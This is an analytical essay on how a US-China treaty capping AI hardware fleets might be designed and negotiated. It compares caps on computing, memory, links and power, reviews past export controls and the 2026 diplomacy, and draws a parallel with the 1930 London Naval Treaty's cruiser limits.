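| Package and country | Best fleet | Binding cap | Computing, million PFLOP/s | Computing used | Memory bandwidth used | Links used | Power used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
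| Equal ceilings, US | 231,000 Rubins and 51,000 Rubin Ultras | Computing | 10 | 100% | 100% | 44% | 69% |
| Equal ceilings, China | 625,000 960PRs | Power | 5 | 50% | 25% | 69% | 100% |
| Computing alone, US | 263,000 Rubin Ultras | Computing | 10 | 100% | no cap | no cap | no cap |
| Computing alone, China | 2.5 million 960DTs | Computing | 10 | 100% | no cap | no cap | no cap |
| Freeze, US | 2 million Rubin Ultras | Computing | 75 | 100% | 48% | 21% | 21% |
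| Freeze, China | 230,000 960PRs and 1.3 million 960DTs | Computing | 7 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 83% |

The same cap binds the American fleet in all three packages, but China's binding cap changes in two. Under equal ceilings, power replaces links as China's binding cap because the 960PR does 3.6 times as much FP4 arithmetic as a 950 per unit of link speed. The American advantage in computing falls from 5:1 to 2:1. If the 960s turn out to need no more power than the 950s, links would still bind China's fleet, but at 7.3 million PFLOP/s, and the American advantage would be 1.4:1.

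China would give up a lot of decode capacity for this. Its 960PRs would have 1.5 million TB/s of memory bandwidth, half the 2026 fleet's total and a quarter of the American total. A fleet of 960DTs under the same power cap would have 4.2 million TB/s but only 1.8 million PFLOP/s.

Huawei could probably supply such a fleet quickly. It reportedly planned to ship 750,000 950PRs in 2026, more than the 625,000 960PRs the caps allow. Nvidia would need about ten days to supply one, since Epoch AI forecasts that it will make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028. Supply limits matter more for the frozen Chinese fleet. At Epoch AI's forecast of about 1 million H100-equivalents a year from Chinese-made HBM, making the 1.3 million 960DTs would take about 16 months.

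China would no longer be years away from the ceiling on computing alone. It already owns about 7 million PFLOP/s, so adding 375,000 960PRs would bring it there. A package that limits only the United States in 2026 would therefore limit both countries by about 2028.

### If the stock estimates are wrong by a factor of two

Under the two packages with fixed ceilings, the best legal fleet depends only on the caps and the chips. An error in the stock estimates would therefore change how much each country has to remove when the treaty takes effect, but not the best legal fleet.

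| Removal on the first day, under equal ceilings | Stock half the estimate | Estimate | Stock double the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| American computing | 73% | 87% | 93% |
| Chinese computing | none | none | 29% |
| Chinese links | 20% | 60% | 80% |

Only one verdict changes, which is whether China exceeds the ceiling on computing.

A freeze would set the caps at the estimates, so errors in the estimates carry directly into the result. The final ratio of 15 to one in computing would be 7.5 to one if China's fleet were twice the estimate in every quantity, and 30 to one if it were half. An error in only one quantity has a less predictable effect. If only the estimate of Chinese computing doubled, the best fleet would stay at 5 million PFLOP/s, because links would still be the limit. If it halved, computing would become the limit, at 3.5 million PFLOP/s.

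Uncertainty about smuggling changes the estimated size of the whole Chinese fleet by less than a factor of two. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips moves the total from 3 million to between 2.6 and 3.9 million. Estimates made with other methods differ by more. ChinaTalk worked backwards from the AI services that Chinese companies run and found that they need at least 431,000 H100-equivalents for inference and about 128,000 for training. Together, that is less than a third of the 1.8 million estimated for the end of 2025, but it is a minimum, and idle chips or uncounted work could account for the difference.

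A freeze would also probably be out of date before negotiators finished. If the two governments agreed to freeze their holdings at the end-2025 level but did not sign until a year later, American owners would have to remove about 63% of their computing power and Chinese owners about 40%.

### What designers do with an uncapped quantity

The calculations so far use chips that the makers have already planned. A treaty would also change what they design, as American export controls already have. The rule of October 2022 restricted only chips with both high performance and fast links, so Nvidia sold China the H800, which had slower links than the H100. In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes these rules, announced that it would drop link bandwidth as a parameter and add a limit on performance density, a chip's processing score divided by the area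 of its silicon (BIS 2023). The text in the Federal Register (2023) replaced the old criteria with two simplified paragraphs.

According to Export Compliance Daily, the rule's lower thresholds covered chips with a score of 2,400 or more and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2. The score is Total Processing Performance, which the MIRI drafts also use. A chip scoring just under 2,400 could avoid the rule if it had at least 750 square millimetres of silicon, because its density would then be below 3.2. It would have about 15% of an H100's computing power, but the rule set no limit on its memory or links.

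Nvidia's H20 fitted this gap, and Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) describes it as explicitly designed to comply. A comparison relayed by TrendForce implies that the H20 has about 96 GB of memory, more than the H100's 80 GB. ChinaTalk thinks China acquired 1.5 million H20s. Together they have the computing power of at most 230,000 H100s, but if each reads its memory as fast as an H100, they have the memory bandwidth of 1.5 million H100s.

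Washington closed the gap in April 2025. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a filing that since 9 April it had needed a licence to export to China the H20 and any other chip matching the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government said it was concerned that buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, by Nellis and Freifeld, reports that the requirement also covered AMD's MI308. Nvidia (2025) reported in May that its final charge was $4.5 billion, in a quarter when it had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s. Fortune (2025) reported that by late July the administration had signalled that it might allow the sales again as part of a trade truce.

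The export rule limited each chip but not how many a buyer could have, so it is an imperfect guide to a national cap. But a national cap on computing alone would also favor chips with high memory bandwidth relative to their computing power. Under a cap of 10 million PFLOP/s in FP8, a country could own 33 million chips like the H20, with about ten times the total memory bandwidth of the Rubins allowed under the same cap.

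Huawei already sells a card, the Atlas 350, that would get around a link cap if inspectors counted links as wired. It carries a slower 950PR with 1.56 PFLOP/s in FP4. According to Lockwood, cards wired in groups of four have link speeds of 318 GB/s in both directions combined, or about 0.16 TB/s one way, although the chip is rated at 1 TB/s. At the wired speed, a cap of 1 million TB/s would permit 6.3 million cards with 9.8 million PFLOP/s, almost the whole computing allowance. The power cap in the package of equal ceilings prevents this, because 1.5 GW would run only 1.25 million cards, with about 2 million PFLOP/s. Counting links at the chip's rating would also prevent it, but would count links that owners can't use.

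### Signs of a badly chosen package

Negotiators could look for three faults before signing, mostly by rerunning the same calculation.

A package can include a cap that never binds anyone. In the freeze, neither country reaches the power cap in either year, so removing it would not change any of the four fleets. Inspectors would still have to meter every site to enforce it. But a cap that doesn't bind can be useful if it blocks a way around the other caps, as the power cap does for the Atlas 350 under equal ceilings. To find out whether a cap does this, negotiators would have to rerun the calculation without it, using chips that could be designed to exploit its absence.

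A single new generation of chips can void a cap. Under equal ceilings, the link cap holds China to 2 million PFLOP/s with the 950s, but on its own it would allow 7.3 million with the 960PR, due in 2027. New chips can also make a cap tighter. Rubin Ultra would have about 50% more memory bandwidth per PFLOP/s than Rubin, so a fleet of only Rubin Ultras would reach the memory bandwidth cap at 7.4 million PFLOP/s. American owners could avoid this tighter limit only if Nvidia kept making the older Rubin.

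The last is a cap that binds one country from the first day and leaves the other room to grow. Under the ceiling on computing alone, American owners would have to remove about 65 million PFLOP/s at the end of 2026, while Chinese owners could add another 3 million. The final allowances would be identical, so a draft would need to list each country's current holdings beside the ceilings to show the difference.

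## Predict what each government would demand and trade

Neither government has published a position on any of these caps, so predictions of their demands have to be based on what officials have said about AI and chip exports and what each country would lose under each cap.

### What officials have said and done

The two governments first held formal talks on the dangers of AI in Geneva in 2024, and the talks went badly. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials "naturally view" American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap". Even so, that November both sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

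Like that one, the agreements of 2026 leave both fleets alone. The September summit produced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the channel with Chinese officials, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which carries the Reuters report of the speech, he proposed no limit on hardware.

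Six days later, Washington tightened its chip controls. The new rule requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million points of Total Processing Performance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 H100s. It is also about 86 Rubins, slightly more than one rack. Linked data centres count together, and a company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company that files monthly reports.

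China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026), and its Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). The presidents still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule was due to take effect. They agreed to draw up an action plan for US-China relations (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Xi asked for closer coordination to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan*, 2026), while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China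 Safety Coordination*, 2026).

The understanding on human control of military decisions came out of the same meeting. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Both governments also reject slowing AI down. In September Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, urged companies to advance their models more slowly. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that "fear-mongering" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that Trump called the fears a "hoax" and said the United States must beat China. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Chinese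 AI experts rejected the same appeals from American executives in December.

Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that on 4 December Guo warned Washington against using export controls to build a "technological iron curtain". A congressional committee had revealed that the Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). If all of these were H200s, they would have slightly more computing power than all the chips Huawei was expected to make in 2026. Most of them have probably not arrived. On 20 November Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for H200s, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should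 involve humans, Bessent says*, and Nvidia said in August that its sales to Chinese data centres were near zero.

### Positions on each cap

The positions below are inferences based on the assumption that each government wants its own companies to have as much useful computing power as possible relative to the other's.

Washington would resist an equal ceiling on computing power more than any other cap. The illustrative ceiling of 10 million PFLOP/s would have removed almost nine-tenths of American computing power and none of China's. Beijing would probably propose it for the same reason, and would call it fair because both countries would face the same limit. Beijing would also like a ceiling on the speed of each chip, since a limit at the B300's FP8 speed would ban Rubin and allow every Ascend planned before 2029.

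Equal caps on power and memory suit Washington better, because Nvidia's chips do more arithmetic with each watt and each gigabyte. But American owners benefit only if the caps are high. The American fleet needs about 35 GW, so at a cap of 35 GW its owners would lose no computing power, and they could double or triple it by replacing old chips with Rubins. China needs about 6 GW and adds perhaps 2.5 GW of chips a year, so it would take more than a decade to reach the same cap. A cap of 10 GW would constrain China within about two years, but American owners would have to switch off more than two-thirds of their load on the first day. Memory caps work the same way, so an equal power or memory cap that Washington could sign would do little to constrain China for years.

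Whether Washington would want to limit domain size depends on how the limit is defined, since a plain limit of 72 chips would break up Google's pods as well as Huawei's systems. American negotiators would probably ask for a limit on the number of chips that can all exchange data at full speed at once, which would restrict the CloudMatrix but not Google's pods. Beijing would prefer to limit the computing power of each domain, because that could restrict Google without affecting the Atlas 950.

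Washington could offer a higher cap on total link bandwidth. Under the packages tested earlier, the American fleets used less than half of their link allowance, so raising the cap would not hurt American owners. It would help China a lot while Huawei sells the 950, but much less once the 960PR arrives in 2027, because that chip does far more arithmetic for the same link speed. Washington would therefore have to offer the concession soon to get something in return.

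Beijing's largest demand would probably be relief from the HBM controls in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). No Chinese official has publicly made such relief a condition of accepting a cap. But the Commerce Ministry said in June that Washington should "stop its discriminatory measures against China", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). China's delegates also raised export controls at Geneva when the Americans wanted to discuss something else, and they would almost certainly do so again in talks about hardware.

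| Cap | Washington would probably ask for | Beijing would probably ask for | Cheapest concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing | A ratio near the present one, or no cap | Equal ceilings | Beijing could accept an equal ceiling that it won't reach until about 2028 |
| Speed of each chip | No limit | A limit below Rubin | Beijing could accept a limit above its own chips |
| Memory | Equal caps in gigabytes or stacks | A cap in TB/s, and foreign HBM | Beijing could accept a cap in gigabytes that expires soon |
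| Chips per domain | A limit on fully connected chips | A limit on each domain's computing power | Beijing could give up domains of more than 4,096 chips, which Huawei has announced but not shown |
| Total link bandwidth | Equal ceilings | A high ceiling or none | Washington could accept a high ceiling |
| Power | Equal ceilings near present American use | More power for less efficient chips | Beijing could accept a ceiling that it won't reach for a decade |

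### Does a shortage make a concession cheap?

In most of the last column, a country concedes most easily where its own supply is already more limited than the other's, because the treaty takes away only what it couldn't have had. This rule works well for computing. Huawei's output keeps China far below an equal ceiling, while American owners can buy as many chips as Nvidia and Google can make, so only China can accept the ceiling.

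The rule works less well for power. American developers are the ones waiting for grid connections, so under the rule Washington should give way. It could do so by accepting a cap that matched what utilities expect to connect anyway. But that would be a small concession mainly because Rubin chips do so much computing per watt. If Huawei's chips were more efficient, American negotiators would have good reason to refuse an equal cap, however long developers had to wait for the grid.

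China's response to a memory cap is harder to predict. China is short of HBM, so by the rule it should sign readily, but it expects its own manufacturers to end the shortage, and it regards the loss of foreign supply as a harm that Washington inflicted and should undo. A permanent cap would keep China near its present disadvantage even after the causes of the shortage were gone. This matters more the longer the treaty lasts. A cap of 1 billion GB that expired at the end of 2027 would barely constrain China, which would have only about 800 million GB by then. If the cap ran until 2030, China would be giving up several years of CXMT's growth.

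China's response to the H200 is also evidence against the rule. Chinese companies ordered few of the chips, though they could have used them to ease a shortage that Huawei can't fill. Bessent says this is because they are trying to "build out their own chip stack". If so, China is already accepting less computing power now in return for independence later, and its negotiators would judge a cap more by its effect on Huawei and CXMT in 2030 than by how much computing power it allowed China in 2027.

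A better version of the rule is that a government gives up little by accepting a cap on hardware it lacks if the shortage will outlast the treaty. This favours short agreements. The two governments could also disagree about how large a concession the same cap is simply because they have different forecasts of Chinese HBM supply, and such forecasts vary widely.

### Equal numbers, ratios and overseas chips

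Equal ceilings would not require either government to admit to being behind. Bessent said in November that he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", and Xi used the phrase "respect, fairness and reciprocity" in Shenzhen. Neither man was talking about chips, but Chinese negotiators could easily quote both in support of equal ceilings. American negotiators would want a ratio close to the present one, in which the American fleet is 8 to 13 times as large as China's.

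A ratio might be the better deal for Beijing, because fixing it at 10 to 1 in 2027 would stop the gap between the fleets from growing, but it would be hard to defend in public. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. A government that believes this won't want its inferiority written into a treaty, even if the ratio is better for it than forecast.

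The American side is suspicious too. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in earlier negotiations, including those over China's entry to the World Trade Organization, in which Beijing argued that it was behind and won concessions that Washington later regretted. American officials who remember those talks would probably see any extra allowance for weak chips as another such concession.

Negotiators would also have to decide which country's total overseas chips count toward. Washington has in effect already chosen a test for China, since its November rule depends on who uses the computing, however many companies stand between the chip and the customer. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers firms that train or provide models for Chinese companies. If a treaty used the same test, the roughly one million H100-equivalents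 that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent abroad would count as Chinese, raising China's total by about a third.

Beijing would object that Washington was counting rented chips against China's cap while restricting access to them. Existing data centres have until about 17 February 2027 to get licences, and if few succeed, there will be much less rented computing to count. Chinese negotiators could also ask for the cap to adopt the licensing rule's exemptions, such as the one for computing used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what shoppers and social media users see. China's internet companies run many of these systems, and a cap on all accelerators would count the chips they use.

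For American chips, Beijing would want to count by owner, so that an American company couldn't escape a cap by building in Malaysia. It could also cite the rule here, arguing that if Washington assigns a company its ultimate parent's nationality for export controls, inspectors should do the same when they count chips. American companies' monthly reports on shipments to the five newly controlled countries will list the product, quantity, processing score and destination, which is much of what a register of overseas chips would need. Host governments are starting to collect similar records. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'*, in The Standard, reports that an American official has praised Singapore's cooperation with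 the new rule. Host governments would not be parties to a two-country treaty, so both sides would depend on their goodwill.

### The cruiser dispute of 1927–1930

Britain and the United States once had a similar problem with warships. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on the total, so navies started building cruisers up to the limit. At Geneva in 1927, the two governments tried to agree on totals. The United States had few overseas bases and wanted large cruisers with 8-inch guns, which could cross the Pacific and fight on arrival. It suggested between 250,000 and 300,000 tons of cruisers for each country. Britain had bases around the world and long trade routes to guard, so it wanted about 70 cruisers, most of them smaller ships with 6-inch guns. A single tonnage limit would have let the Americans build only large ships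 and left the British with too few ships. The conference ended in August without an agreement.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 divided cruisers into two categories, with a separate limit for each:

| Cruisers, tons | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Guns of 6.1 inches or less | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Total | 323,500 | 339,000 | 208,850 |

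Britain and the United States each got more of the type of cruiser it wanted, and their total cruiser tonnages were within 5% of each other. Under an exchange rate in Article 18, the United States could swap each of its last three 10,000-ton heavy cruisers for 15,166 tons of light cruisers. If it swapped all three, its total would almost exactly equal Britain's. Before the conference, American officials had promised a "yardstick", a formula for converting any cruiser into a standard one, as analysts now convert chips into H100s, but the treaty went into force without one.

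The parallel with chips is close in one respect. American chips are strongest in computing power, while Chinese chips have more memory and link speed relative to their computing power, so a limit on any one quantity favours one side. But the settlement depended on more than dividing cruisers into types. By 1930 the British government had cut its demand from 70 cruisers to 50 and accepted that the American navy should equal its own. The United States and China have made no such bargain about their AI fleets, which are much further apart in size than those two navies were.

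The dispute is also poor evidence for the rule about shortages. In 1927 the United States had not finished any modern 8-inch cruisers, and Congress was slow to pay for them. Under the rule, American negotiators should have given up heavy cruisers easily, but they insisted on them for three years because they were bargaining over the navy they planned to have.

Japan's response to the treaty should worry anyone who proposes a ratio. Japan accepted 60% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers and 70% in light ones, but its naval officers resented the limits, and in December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the naval treaties at the end of 1936. Its designers had meanwhile used the light category as fully as they could. They gave the *Mogami* class fifteen 6.1-inch guns, which Japan replaced with 8-inch guns after the limits lapsed.

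### One trade that both might accept

A London-style settlement for AI would give the United States more computing power and China a larger share of memory bandwidth. The numbers below are illustrative, and the computing figures are in FP8 because estimates of current fleets are most reliable in that format.

| Ceiling until the end of 2030 | United States | China | Ratio | Ratio at end of 2026 |
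|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, million PFLOP/s | 150 (has ~75) | 15 (has ~6) | 10:1 | ~13:1 |
| Memory bandwidth, million TB/s | 200 (has ~127) | 50 (has ~13) | 4:1 | ~10:1 |

Both countries would reach the bandwidth ceiling just before the computing ceiling. American owners could add 3.8 million Rubins and Chinese owners about 3.8 million Ascend 960DTs. Beijing could therefore truthfully tell its public that each country may add about the same number of chips, and Washington could say, also truthfully, that it keeps ten times the computing power.

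Washington would also license 100 million GB of HBM a year for chips at registered Chinese sites, slightly less than Samsung shipped to China in the month before the controls took full effect. At Huawei's current assembly losses, that would be enough memory for about 280,000 of its 960DT chips a year, equivalent to roughly 280,000 H100s, or about 1% of what Nvidia made in 2026.

In return, Beijing would register its whole fleet, including the smuggled chips, which Washington would have to let it declare without penalty. Each chip would count toward the ceilings of the country where its owner's ultimate parent is based, except that rentals above the November rule's threshold of 12 million points would count toward the renter's country. Chinese companies' present rentals would then use about 13% of China's computing ceiling. A clause like Article 18 could let either country swap part of one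 ceiling for more of the other at a fixed rate, so the governments wouldn't have to renegotiate whenever a new chip differed from its roadmap.

The weakness of this trade is its timing. American owners could buy 3.8 million Rubins in about a year and a half at their 2026 pace, or in about seven months if their purchases keep growing as they have. Huawei would need almost four years to make 3.8 million 960DTs at the rate Epoch AI forecasts for 2028, or three years with the licensed HBM. So the American fleet would stop growing in 2027 or 2028 and the Chinese fleet around 2030. Washington would be settling for a fixed lead of ten to one when its lead is now widening. It might do that if it had already decided to slow its own developers and wanted to be sure that China wouldn't use the time to catch up, but no American official has suggested this.

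The American concession would also be harder to reverse than the Chinese one. If China left the treaty in 2029, it would keep the HBM. If the United States left, it could buy more chips but couldn't recover the memory. Negotiators could reduce this risk by releasing the HBM in small yearly amounts. American officials might also dislike giving China more bandwidth. Bessent has complained of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use against computer systems, and faster decode would let people run more copies of them.

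Beijing has its own reasons to refuse. It would have to publish a ceiling one-tenth of the American one and admit inspectors who could count the American chips it had smuggled. A later president or Congress could also stop the HBM licences while China's ceilings stayed in force. Given Sullivan's remark about traps, Chinese negotiators would surely raise that possibility, and they could ask for a clause suspending the ceilings if HBM shipments stopped.

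### Why there may be no bargain over hardware

Many people who follow these talks think neither government will bargain over hardware, and the events of 2026 mostly support them. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. The American argument is that export controls already give the United States what a treaty would offer. They hold Huawei's output to less than 4% of Nvidia's without limiting American companies or letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres, and Washington can tighten them whenever it likes. A treaty would replace these one-sided limits with limits on both countries, which would leave the United States, the stronger of the two, worse off.

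The November rule is good evidence for this. Washington released it three days before the Shenzhen meeting and apparently asked for nothing in exchange. Beijing protested, but Xi still met Trump and reached the understanding on military decisions. If Washington can tighten its controls and still get the safety agreements it wants, it has little reason to trade the controls for a hardware treaty. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times in May that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks on AI governance with China, because they saw a winner-take-all race. His point about formal talks is out of date since the two governments agreed to a dialogue in September, but Bessent still says that American labs must keep their lead.

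Congress may make the export controls harder to trade away. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes several bills that members want to attach to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role in any change to the export rules, the Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track where their processors are, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling China chipmaking equipment. Senators from both parties support the bills. If the AI Overwatch Act passes, a president who wanted to offer China HBM in exchange for a computing ceiling might be unable to promise it, which would give Beijing less reason to negotiate. But the Chip Security Act might help a treaty, since inspectors would need the same information about where chips are.

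China has less reason to bargain than its chip shortage suggests. According to Gulf News, Alibaba says it is training its next flagship model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. The article also reports that the November rule has slowed work on some Chinese models. Such companies want the controls lifted, but each year they manage without Nvidia makes them less willing to accept a cap in return.

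The best evidence on the other side is that Washington has already bargained with chip exports. In 2025 the administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales again as part of a trade truce, and that December it approved H200 sales. It then showed Nvidia its draft conditions for those sales, and Nvidia passed on edits from Alibaba and ByteDance. Export controls are evidently negotiable when Trump wants something from Beijing. So far he has wanted tariff cuts and farm purchases, and neither government has offered to limit its own chip fleet.

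A hardware bargain looks unlikely over the next year or two. It would become more plausible if the American government decided that its own companies had to slow down, perhaps after a serious accident. Washington would then need some assurance about China, which export controls alone don't provide because they limit what China can buy without letting anyone count what it has. A smaller deal could come sooner, through trade talks. The truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and the two presidents expect to meet before then at the G20 summit in Miami, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). If chips or HBM come up there, Beijing will more probably offer to buy soybeans than to limit Huawei.
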